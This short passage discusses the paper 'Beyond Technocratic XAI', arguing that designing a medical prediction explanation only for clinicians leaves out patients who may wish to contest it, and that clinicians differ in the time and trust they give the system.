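Starting with the stakeholder reveals a different kind of omission. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* notes that designing the chart for the clinician leaves out the patient, who has the most at stake and may want to contest the prediction. A designer could specify the foil, baseline and feature unit perfectly and still not notice that the patient gets no explanation. The paper also notes that a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor have different amounts of time and trust to give the system.
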